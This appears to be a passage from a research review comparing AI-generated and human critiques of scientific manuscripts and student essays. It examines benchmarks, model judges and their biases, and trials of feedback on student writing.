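A rating of "correct" also sometimes meant only that a criticism seemed plausible. The scientists spent an average of about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the paper. One scientist accepted several criticisms while noting that they were not an expert in the procedure. Two others disagreed about whether a paper's data files were available. One found them in the download, while the other found empty files there and the real ones elsewhere.

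The instructions favoured the models on significance. Journal reviewers usually list small corrections as well as large problems, but the prompt told the models to leave small ones out. The team describes the limit of five criticisms as a stricter test for the models, but it also meant they could submit only their strongest points. In a later test, GPT-5.4 made about twice as many criticisms when the limit rose to 15, and a model judge rated them just as highly. This suggests the limit made little difference to the ratings, but the prompt still asked only for significant problems.

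The models' training data may also have included some of these papers or their reviews. Blocking the publisher's websites could not prevent that. One rater noticed that Claude had cited the published version of the manuscript it was reviewing.

The models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones. Scientists haven't rated the newer models' criticisms, so nobody knows whether they make fewer incorrect ones.

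### PeerReview Bench

To test newer models without another 469 hours of expert work, Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench from 78 of the papers. A model judge decides which of a reviewer's criticisms are correct, significant and well supported, and precision here is the share that meet all three criteria. The detection rate is the share of the best human criticisms that the reviewer also makes. The F1 score combines the two:

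F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The team calculated all three for each paper and then averaged them. The table gives the results for seven of the twelve models, each limited to five criticisms per paper.

| Model | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5% | 38.4% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8% | 35.5% | 48.5 |
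| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 32.3% | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4% | 37.7% | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 13.9% | 22.6 |

The newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did no better overall than the older ones. GPT-5.4 made fewer criticisms than GPT-5.2 and matched fewer of the human criticisms, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate was less than half its predecessor's.

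The precision figures are much less reliable than the scientists' ratings. The scientists found that 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three criteria, while the model judge's figure was 88.9%. The judge's figure was 22 points higher than the scientists' for Claude Opus 4.5, but only 3 points higher for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used new reviews from the same models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points. The judge therefore seems to rate criticisms too highly, and more so for some models than others.

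The researchers tested possible judges on the 908 criticisms that two scientists had rated. The judges agreed with a scientist about as often as the scientists agreed with each other, but their errors were not spread evenly between criticisms by models and by humans. GPT-5.4, as a judge, accepted 13 criticisms that both scientists had rejected, and 10 of those came from models, although models had written only 37% of the criticisms. It often gave credit for precise technical language without checking the claim. It also rejected 41 criticisms that both scientists had accepted, often because the paper dealt with part of the problem, and humans had written 29 of those. The three judges agreed with each other on significance 85% to 89% of the time but with the scientists only 54% to 65% of the time, so a vote among them would not remove the bias.

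The detection rate is limited in a different way because it uses human reviews as an answer key, which Deng and colleagues warn against. PeerReview Bench removes the human criticisms that scientists rated poorly, which eliminates most of the reviewers' mistakes but doesn't account for flaws they missed.

The researchers also turned their agent into a public tool for authors, CMU (Carnegie Mellon University) Paper Reviewer. It attaches a proposed edit or piece of code to each criticism, lets authors dispute its criticisms, and can exclude evidence published after the manuscript. The researchers compared it with two free services on their benchmark.

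| Tool | Precision | Detection rate | F1 | Criticisms per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer (GPT-5.4, up to 15 criticisms) | 95.5% | 42.3% | 58.6 | 7.4 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 59.8% | 45.4% | 51.7 | 11.1 |
| OpenAIReview (Claude Opus 4.7) | 57.6% | 41.0% | 47.9 | 18.6 |

The three tools found similar shares of the human criticisms, with Stanford's slightly ahead. CMU Paper Reviewer's advantage is almost entirely in precision, which CMU highlights on the project's website. The same team designed the tool and the benchmark, and the tool is instructed to produce criticisms with the qualities that the judge checks for. Since the judge rated GPT-5.2 much more highly than the scientists did, a specialist would probably reject far more than one in twenty of CMU Paper Reviewer's criticisms.

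## Editors' and authors' judgments of whole reviews

Authors and editors receive a critique as a whole, so several studies have asked people, or a model standing in for them, which of two complete reviews is better. The models' reviews often win, but not always because their objections are deeper. Suppose one review of the camera memo makes eight polite, correct comments about its spelling, its lack of a map and the traffic studies it could have cited, while another is one blunt line about the lack of figures for junctions without cameras. Many readers would call the longer review more thorough and more helpful, especially if they had not read the memo.

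Judgments of a whole review can also differ from judgments of its individual criticisms. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had a higher share of fully successful criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer. But CMU reports that GPT-5.2's full reviews matched or beat that reviewer's on only 48.6% of papers.

### Claude against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most lopsided result. The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. The reviewers read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and try to help the author revise. Their reviews are good by human standards, since 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of theirs as high or very high. Ten manuscripts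 had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had a prompt written for it and web search, which it used about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews in pairs, ranking them overall and in up to seven areas: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. A model judge may favour whichever text comes first, so GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times.

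According to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), GPT-5.5 chose Claude's review over the human one in 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two its choice depended on the order of the reviews. One of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Claude's reviews also came out ahead in all seven areas.

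Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten randomly chosen pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them. They preferred Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). With so few judgments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, but even 70% would be a clear preference.

King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. In Claude's matched reviews, 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) were incorrect, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in the human reviews. The human reviews averaged a little over one incorrect claim each, and Claude's averaged less than 0.5.

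Kim and colleagues found the opposite, that the models they tested were wrong more often than the top-rated human. Opus 4.8 is newer than any model whose criticisms their scientists rated, which may explain part of the difference. But King and Worthington also defined errors more narrowly, counting a claim as wrong only when the manuscript contained evidence against it. Kim's scientists most often complained that the models ignored what a field accepts as normal. A criticism of that kind would usually pass King and Worthington's check, because nothing in the manuscript contradicts it.

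### Do models prefer reviews by other models?

A model judge can prefer another model's writing almost every time, even when experts prefer human writing. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared drafts of literature reviews, which summarise research on a topic. Experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen model, acting as judge, gave the human drafts an Elo score of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts a score of 2490. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the gap between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. This gap implies that the judge would prefer the human draft about once in 280,000 comparisons.

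To guard against this bias, King and Worthington used a judge, GPT-5.5, from a different company than their reviewer, Claude. They also rewrote the human reviews in Claude's style, and *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that Claude's reviews kept their advantage. The advantage also held among pairs of similar length, so GPT-5.5's preference was probably not just due to polish or length.

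It could still have favoured the kinds of points models make. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers' scores for ICLR 2026 papers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Part of that gap is due to noise in the human scores. An experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected with different reviewers.

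The text of the AI reviews was also more alike than that of the human reviews. For 60 ICLR papers, Baumann and colleagues measured the similarity between reviews of the same paper, on a scale where identical reviews score 1. Human reviews averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882, and the difference was larger in the sections on weaknesses and questions. This measure picks up shared wording as well as shared ideas, and some of the AI wording was formulaic. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while even the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

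Li uses this work to criticise King and Worthington for having one model judge another. It supports the criticism only indirectly, because Baumann and colleagues studied models that review papers, not models that choose between reviews. But if GPT-5.5 would have raised many of the same points as Claude, it might well rate those points as the important ones. Rewriting the human reviews in another style would not remove that bias. Using a judge from a different company than the reviewer would not remove it either, because Baumann and colleagues found the similarity among reviewers built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that made King and Worthington's judge and reviewer.

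The style check better addresses another of Baumann and colleagues' results. They had a model rewrite papers without running new experiments, for about 25 cents each, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support, but most of the changes were stylistic. Models that reward such changes in papers might also reward them in reviews, and King and Worthington tested this possibility.

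### Judges who had not read the papers

Only the editors' judgments could show whether people shared GPT-5.5's preference, and the editors mostly did. But Li objects that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they could not judge the reviews' scientific depth. EconoTimes reports that they had not read the manuscripts at all. An editor who hasn't read the manuscript can tell whether an objection is clear, specific and serious if true, but not whether it is true or whether the review missed the paper's worst flaw.

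GPT-5.5 had also made its main ranking from the reviews alone. When King and Worthington later gave it the full manuscripts, it still chose Claude's review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). So GPT-5.5 did not choose Claude's reviews only because it had not seen the papers. This does not answer Li's objection, because the judge was still a model. The check of incorrect claims helps more, since it makes it unlikely that the editors were simply misled by confident falsehoods. But no person who knew a paper well compared its two reviews.

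The reviewers' instructions also affect what a win means. RapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive, constructive advice and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. King and Worthington contrast this with journal reviewers who look for a fatal flaw on page 3 so that they can stop reading. A review that identifies one fatal flaw may be the most valuable one an author gets, but a judge who rewards comprehensive advice could rank it second. Claude won on methods and weaknesses as well as on presentation, which is some evidence that its reviews had substance, but GPT-5.5 produced those rankings.

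Erz (2026) lists further objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*: almost all the papers were quantitative, the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects, and a model generated the areas of comparison, although King and Worthington had experts check them. Erz also praises the study's many robustness checks and agrees that models are excellent at reviewing papers.

### A review for every paper at AAAI-26

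In the largest trial, the people rating the reviews knew the papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The system used GPT-5 to examine the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised its own draft before writing the final review. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

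Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, in each of which they rated their agreement with statements about one review on a scale from −2 to 2. The table compares the average ratings of AI and human reviews for eight of the nine criteria.

| Criterion | AI reviews compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent had not considered | Better by 0.61 |
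| Suggesting improvements to presentation | Better by 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | Better by 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasising minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Making technical errors | Worse by 0.22 |
| Making wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

These averages cover all respondents. The differences were consistently larger among authors than among committee members.

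The pooled figures may exaggerate the AI's advantages, because authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors are harsher raters, that imbalance alone would lower the scores of human reviews. The AI reviews also contained no scores or recommendations, so no author could blame one for recommending rejection. Resentment over rejection cannot fully explain the AI's advantages, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

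The written comments are more informative about depth. GPT-5.4 sorted the points in 320 responses by theme. The most common complaint was that the reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Nitpicking was second and excessive length third. People also complained about misreadings and a shallow understanding of the field. One author, who was mostly impressed, wrote that the review leaned towards exhaustive checklists and didn't make clear enough which problems mattered most.

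Committee members' answers were similarly mixed. While 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. A newly discovered flaw in a paper's central argument ought to change a reader's evaluation, so either the AI reviews seldom found one that the committee members did not already know about, or the members did not believe the reviews.

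Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It did worst on errors about significance, finding 44.8%. The stage devoted to significance had found 53.2% of these errors by itself, so the system sometimes detected an error and then left it out of the final review. These omissions support the complaint about priorities. Longer reviews would not necessarily help, because respondents already found the reviews too long.

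### Comparisons at journals

Studies at journals have reached conflicting results. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. They generated reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini in "deep research" mode, but did not specify the versions. Two investigators put all 118 human and AI reviews into the same format and removed telltale features such as bullet points and formulaic openings. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 in each of seven areas, without knowing its origin.

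The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The gap was largest for precision, which covered specificity and accuracy (1.90 against 1.44), and for balance (1.88 against 1.42). The team reports significantly higher scores for the AI reviews in five areas, but comprehension of the manuscript also met their threshold for significance, which would make six.

An average so close to the maximum means that the editors found almost every AI review adequate in almost every respect, but it doesn't show whether any of those reviews raised a brilliant objection. The human totals varied more than twice as much as the AI totals, so the gap may come partly from some poor human reviews, and a good human reviewer may have been just as useful as the AI.

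The AI had no such lead in its recommendations, which matched the journal's decision for 27 of the 40 papers (68%). The majority view of the human reviewers matched it for 23 of 32 (72%). The human reviewers had an advantage, since the editors presumably took their reviews into account when deciding. The AI had no influence on the decision, so doing about as well was a respectable result. But agreement with an editor's decision does not show that the AI found the right flaws.

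According to King and Worthington's summary, Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) studied 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, and found that human reviewers' reports raised more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. King and Worthington do not specify the version of ChatGPT, and versions differ greatly in ability. The two journals' results are compatible even if the models were equally good, because a review could satisfy an editor on every item of a short scoring form and still make fewer distinct points than a human report.

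Authors also preferred human reviews in a survey reported in *How do authors want to use AI for review?* (Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi, 2026). The respondents had posted preprints and received human reviews through Review Commons, a service that reviews papers without deciding whether to publish them. They then received a review from qed, a commercial tool that breaks a paper into a tree of claims and looks for gaps in the support for each one, which is close to searching directly for reasoning flaws.

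The 109 authors who gave ratings scored the human reviews higher than the AI reviews for detail, insight, evidence, constructive suggestions and identifying the most relevant gaps. They scored the two about the same for clarity and politeness. The authors knew which review was which, so prejudice for or against AI could have affected the ratings. They also compared a single AI review with the combined work of several human reviewers, usually three, which gave the human reviews an advantage on detail.

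Two of the three researchers had founded qed, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain a result that favoured the human reviews. But one author found qed "much more to the point than the human reviewers." Another wanted to use AI before submission to catch the "stock critiques" that human reviewers might raise. Checking one's own manuscript was also the most popular of nine proposed uses of AI.

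### Model feedback on human reviews

A model can also help by commenting on a human review. Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this at ICLR 2025 in a randomised experiment involving more than 20,000 reviews, and the feedback made reviewers' comments more specific and actionable. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback updated their reviews.

More specific comments help, since many criticisms are poor only because they are vague. After such a prompt, a reviewer who had asked the town for "more detail on the methodology" might instead ask how it chose the twelve junctions. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether models can find flaws by themselves.

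### Why the results conflict

The comparisons differ in several ways at once.

| Study | AI reviewer | Who judged | Preferred reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5, and three editors who had not read the papers | AI |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 in a multi-stage system | Authors and committee members | AI on six of nine criteria |
| Zancanaro and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini | Two editors | AI |
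| Lemberger and colleagues | qed v1.0 | Authors | Human on five of seven criteria |

Newer models probably account for some of the pattern. The version of qed that Lemberger and colleagues tested had a training cutoff of October 2024, and its makers have since released more advanced versions. Older general-purpose models also did badly. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, a study of ophthalmology manuscripts, concluded that comments from ChatGPT 4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash needed more work on quality, detail and support from the literature, and that both models tended to avoid recommending acceptance or rejection. But Opus 4.8, the newest model known to have been tested, was also assessed by the judge most likely to favour it. Asking authors to rate reviews by Opus 4.8, or asking GPT-5.5 to judge reviews by older models, would help separate the effect of the model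 from the effect of the judge.

The choice of judge also matters. In the AAAI-26 survey, authors and reviewers both rated AI reviews higher than human ones on most criteria, and authors were the more enthusiastic. This is a large exception to Li's conclusion that AI reviews are generally worse "when you ask the authors or the reviewers." Authors know their paper better than anyone, but as Li acknowledges, they may favour whichever review asks them to do less. An experiment at NeurIPS 2026 avoids some of these problems. According to Baumann and colleagues, it randomly assigns reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewing, then assess the reviews without knowing what AI help, if any, the reviewer had.

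Li's more important point is that authors at AAAI-26 and authors who use rapidPeer can take the two best suggestions from a long list and ignore the rest, whereas a journal author usually has to answer them all. AAAI-26 did not require a point-by-point reply to the AI, and rapidPeer's reviews are advice on a draft. Li found no study of how AI reviews affect the ordinary journal process.

This problem may soon become real at some journals. Turner highlights one policy that King and Worthington discuss, in which authors would run the journal's official review prompt themselves and submit the AI review with their paper, along with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. Authors could fix real flaws before anyone else saw them, but they would have to explain to an editor why each false objection was wrong.

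## Feedback on student essays

Students are still learning how to argue, so they are less likely than experienced writers to notice when a comment on their essay is false or trivial. Models comment more than teachers do on wording and missing detail, and less on whether a student's ideas fit together. But teachers also make many small corrections, and few studies have measured how well teachers or models respond to an essay's reasoning.

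### ChatGPT and trained educators

*Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* (Steiss, Tate and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that compared feedback on 200 history essays by students in grades 6 to 12 in Southern California. The students had read four sources and argued why the Montgomery bus boycott or the Delano grape strike succeeded. Sixteen experienced educators commented on the essays after three hours of training. The team then asked ChatGPT (version 3.5) for two or three pieces of specific, friendly feedback on each essay.

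A small research team, rather than the students' teachers, scored the feedback from 1 to 5 on five criteria. The scorers could often recognise ChatGPT's style.

| Criterion | Educators | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the standards for this kind of essay | 3.40 | 3.64 |
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 3.65 | 3.27 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 |
| Prioritises what matters most | 3.92 | 3.09 |
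| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 |

The educators had their largest lead on priorities. Feedback lost points there if, for example, it suggested adding a counterargument to an essay that had no clear claim yet. A simple count of topics would class that suggestion as deep because it is about the argument, but it is of little use to a student who hasn't decided what to argue.

The accuracy score for ChatGPT's feedback fell from 4.42 on the weakest essays to 3.31 on the strongest, while the score for educators' feedback fell only from 4.75 to 4.41. Strong essays have fewer obvious problems, but the prompt asked for improvements to every essay, so ChatGPT may have invented problems in the strong ones.

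One student claimed that the bus boycott succeeded because Rosa Parks handed out flyers. The educator asked whether Parks had really distributed them and suggested that it was Jo Ann Robinson and her students. ChatGPT had the same sources but missed the error, and told the student to explain what was on the flyers and how they helped. A student who followed this advice would have elaborated on a false claim. ChatGPT did ask one useful question about the argument: what other factors had contributed to the boycott's success.

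Steiss and colleagues considered the overall gap small and concluded that ChatGPT could be useful for early drafts or when no trained educator was available. In *Comparing generative AI and expert feedback to students' writing*, 89 student teachers who did not know the source of the feedback rated comments from the same generation of ChatGPT as useful for revision on 59% of argumentative texts. Mah, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, found that highly skilled teachers gave feedback at multiple levels and treated students as writers who make their own choices. The researchers did not see the models do either.

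### A newer model and nine teaching assistants

Newer models can write better feedback than people on average, at least on short answers. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) studied feedback on introductory programming questions that ask students to describe in plain English what a piece of code does. OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on 90 student answers, and nine teaching assistants wrote 270 pieces of feedback. Three of the researchers and a language model each scored all of it.

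One rubric for feedback to students rewards comments that acknowledge what the student got right, identify at least one flaw if there is one, give guidance the student can act on, avoid revealing the answer, and sound conversational. Only one of these five criteria is about finding flaws, and any single flaw satisfies it, so a comment that names a minor flaw could score as well as one that names the most serious.

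One teaching assistant often wrote the best feedback, but o1's feedback was rated higher on average than the assistants'. A student who can't choose the assistant would probably do better with the model. The language model judge rated its own feedback more highly than the researchers did, so relying on its ratings alone would have exaggerated the model's lead.

These results may not carry over to essays. The code does one definite thing, so a marker can check whether the student has described it correctly, but an essay about the bus boycott has no single correct answer to check it against.

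Chen and colleagues also describe a study of longer writing by Dai and colleagues, in which GPT-4 commented on 103 project proposals by data science students. The instructors often didn't comment on some aspects of a proposal, such as its novelty. A human assessor approved 90% of GPT-4's comments on the aspects the instructors had skipped, which suggests that teachers, like referees, leave out valid points.

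### Small fixes and requests for more detail

In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on what students would have to do to act on model comments. They collected 3,021 comments that 61 experienced American teachers wrote in the margins of 448 middle and high school essays. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then commented on essays from the same 18 assignments. Like the teachers, the models had to attach each comment to a particular passage.

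The team sorted the comments into five kinds, based on the work students would have to do to address them. A comment could belong to more than one kind.

| Kind | What the student has to do | Sample comment |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Make a straightforward fix | "Fix the spelling of 'necessary.'" |
| Elaborate | Write more of the same kind of thing | "Consider adding more detail here." |
| Connect | Work out how ideas or evidence relate | "This seems to contradict your earlier point. How can both be true?" |
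| Interpret | Work out the significance or implications of an idea | "What can we infer about her feelings from this quote?" |
| Evaluate | Judge whether a claim or choice works | "What might a critic say in response to this argument?" |

Straightforward fixes appeared in 73% of the models' comments and 48% of the teachers', so human comments don't guarantee depth either. The models asked students to elaborate in 28% of comments, compared with 18% for the teachers. But they asked students to connect, interpret or evaluate ideas less often than the teachers did, and under 5% of their comments asked for interpretation.

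Most substantive margin comments on an essay would fall under connecting and evaluating, because they concern whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the claim holds up against an objection. The match is only approximate, since "Add a citation for this statistic" counts as a straightforward fix even if the whole argument depends on the statistic.

The models also supplied corrections more often than the teachers did (in 56% of comments, compared with 25%), gave commands more often (73%, compared with 47%), and asked fewer questions. When a comment corrects a contradiction instead of asking an open question about it, the student doesn't have to work out which claim to keep.

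For one essay on driverless cars, a teacher wrote, "The above quotation does not speak about energy efficiency." This is a substantive criticism because it identifies evidence that does not support the claim. The same teacher told the student to spend more time on a counterargument the essay had raised. A typical comment by GPT-5.2 on this essay was "Try to include a statistic or example from the article." More evidence might well have helped, but the comment does not address what is wrong with the evidence already there. Tan and colleagues took their published examples from the assignments where models and teachers differed most, so the contrast would be smaller for other essays.

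The models' comments on each assignment were also more alike than the teachers'. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where identical comments score 1, teachers' comments averaged 0.246 and the models' between 0.312 and 0.369. GPT-5.2's comments were the most alike, so a more capable model did not give more varied feedback. The gap between teachers and models widened when the team removed quotations of student essays from the comments, which suggests that some of the models' variety came from quoting different sentences. Some repetition is reasonable, since students make some of the same mistakes on the same assignment, but it can also be a sign of generic requests.

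The team tried two ways to make the models' comments more varied. Asking models for 20 different possible responses broadened the vocabulary, but straightforward fixes and commands remained more common than among teachers. The team also fine-tuned two small models on the teachers' comments. These models learned to ask questions but did so too often, in 41.5% of their comments compared with 27% of the teachers'. They relied on stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" whether or not they suited the passage. Only about three quarters of their comments met the study's standards for accuracy and relevance.

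The prompt also affects what models write about. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in a second language. Three models and several human assessors judged each review on nine criteria, from the logic of its structure to its grammar. GPT-4o identified about two problems per comment when asked about all nine criteria at once, and about six when asked about each criterion separately.

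When asked separate questions, the models gave more concrete corrections than the human assessors on criteria such as the logic of the structure. The human assessors wrote more about technical matters such as citations, grammar and vocabulary. A model can therefore comment on more than grammar when the rubric requires it, but a well-organised essay can still have evidence that doesn't support its claims.

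The models in this study found a problem every time they commented. The three main human assessors did so in 56%, 63% and 97% of their comments, and the assessor with the 97% rate commented only about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues treat the models' persistence as an advantage, because models don't tire. It could also be a weakness, since students can't tell which parts of an essay are already good if every comment reports a problem. A model used to check the concrete corrections judged that typically over 90% addressed a real problem, but this does not show that the problems were worth fixing.

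### Valid comments that model judges rejected

Tan and colleagues wanted to compare only acceptable comments, so they had three small models judge each comment for clarity, accuracy and relevance. Claude Sonnet 5 then settled most of the disagreements. This process rated 100% of GPT-5.2's comments as accurate, compared with 88.6% of the teachers'.

The researchers read the teachers' comments that the judges had rejected and found that many were valid. Some were friendly remarks, such as one praising a student for keeping in touch with the library. Others were terse but legitimate corrections, such as "comma after to." The judges also rejected comments that correctly pointed out a contradiction or another problem visible only from the whole essay. Some of the rejected comments were bad, including one that read only "same comment as earlier."

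One essay in the dataset has a contradiction of this kind. The assignment asked students to choose between allowing phones at lunch and banning them from school entirely. The student endorses the ban, then calls phone use at lunch "an excellent idea," and ends by asking the principal to choose the ban. A teacher who wrote "You have been arguing for the other policy" beside the last sentence would correctly identify the essay's most serious flaw, even though that sentence, read alone, is a clear request with nothing obviously wrong with it.

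The judges had the full essay as well as the highlighted passage, so a lack of context does not explain their mistakes. They also made the opposite mistake, accepting comments that something was missing when it appeared elsewhere in the essay. Both mistakes would be likely if the judges compared each comment mainly with the highlighted passage.

These errors favour local comments over comments about the argument as a whole. If wrongly rejected comments were left out of the final counts, the study would have understated how often teachers ask students to connect their ideas. Claude corrected many of the judges' mistakes, and the researchers agreed with it in 96% of 5,000 cases in which it overturned the majority. But Claude reviewed only disagreements about accuracy and relevance, so a mistake that all three judges made would have gone uncorrected.

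### Rubrics that leave out reasoning

Researchers seldom measure the depth of models' feedback, so the shortage of evidence that models give deep feedback is only weak evidence that they can't. *Argumentative essay assessment with LLMs* (Favero, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 studies in which models scored argumentative essays. The studies used 29 sets of essays, whose rubrics named 82 different traits, such as "grammar," "organisation" and "content."

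The team sorted the traits into categories from research on argument quality, and a trait could belong to more than one. In the average dataset, 86% of the traits concerned rhetorical effectiveness, which mostly meant correct language and clear organisation. Only 5% concerned logical cogency, or the quality of the reasoning from premises to a conclusion. That figure slightly understates the attention to reasoning, because the team placed some traits about evidence and support in another category. But in one large set of Chinese entrance-exam essays, even the "content" trait requires only that arguments be complete and related to the topic.

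A model can thus agree closely with human scores even if no one has tested whether it notices bad inferences. The review covers scoring and excludes studies of feedback alone, but feedback researchers often use the same essays and rubrics. *Toward LLM-supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, one attempt to fill the gap, describes a rubric for skills such as evaluating evidence and drawing conclusions. Human raters and models applied the rubric to argumentative essays.

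Chu, Kim and Yi (2026), in *FeedEval*, show how a conventional rubric can limit an otherwise careful evaluation. They trained three small models to judge feedback on student essays, each on one quality:

- Specificity is whether the feedback refers to particular parts of the essay.
- Helpfulness is whether it gives the student something to act on.
- Validity is whether it fits the rubric's description of an essay with that score.

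Three education experts compared pairs of feedback on each quality. The trained models matched the experts' choices 82% of the time on specificity, 86% on helpfulness and 84% on validity, compared with 75%, 62% and 68% for GPT-5.1 with its best prompt. Small models trained this way can therefore predict teachers' preferences better than a much larger model without such training.

However, the validity model is given only the rubric and the feedback, not the essay. It can't detect that a comment gets the student's argument wrong if the comment is plausible for an essay with that score.

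Chu and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 write eight versions of the feedback for each essay and trait, and used their three models to pick the best and worst. The experts rated these picks for 300 essays on a five-point scale. The best versions averaged 4.67 for usefulness in revision, and the worst averaged 1.30. The averages were 3.62 and 1.53 for faithfulness to the essay, and 3.02 and 2.05 for fit with the rubric. All the versions came from the same model, so a student who asks only once may get much worse advice than the model can give.

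### Whether students revise their arguments

Chen and colleagues summarise a randomised trial by Meyer and colleagues (2024), in which 459 grade 10 students learning English as a foreign language wrote argumentative essays in English. One group revised their essays with feedback from GPT-3.5, while the other got only a general instruction to revise.

The group with feedback improved by 0.19 standard deviations more than the group without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with feedback did better than about 58% of the students without it. On a second essay about a new topic, the difference was 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The trial compared the model's feedback with no feedback, so it does not show whether a teacher's comments would have helped more.

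It is also unclear whether the students improved their arguments or only their sentences, because a scoring program trained on expert ratings measured writing performance as a whole. A student could have gained the same number of points by answering a counterargument or by correcting verbs.

A trial by Kinder and colleagues (2025), which Chen and colleagues also summarise, measured reasoning more directly but did not compare drafts. In it, 269 trainee teachers in Germany wrote a paragraph on whether they agreed with a fictitious teacher's diagnosis of a student. Some then got GPT-4 feedback on their own answer, while others got a fixed explanation by an expert. The trainees then judged a new case. Raters who did not know which feedback the trainees had received gave the GPT-4 group slightly higher marks for justifying their decisions, but the two groups were about equally likely to make the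 right decision.

The GPT-4 group also wrote longer answers, and that effect was larger than the improvement in justification, so some of the improvement may have come from writing more. The result is still some evidence that model feedback can affect how people support a claim as well as how they phrase it.

Chu and colleagues also compared drafts, but they used small language models in place of students. Experts preferred the essays revised with the better feedback 70.3% of the time. A small model will follow any comment, whereas a student may misunderstand it, disagree with it or fix only the spelling. To find out whether students revise their arguments, researchers would need to score claims, evidence and counterarguments separately in both drafts.

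### Usefulness and accuracy

In the trial by Meyer and colleagues, students who received the feedback rated it 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the other group rated the general instruction to revise. That difference was about six times the size of the improvement in their essays. The two figures measure different things, but a survey alone would have made the feedback seem more helpful than it was.

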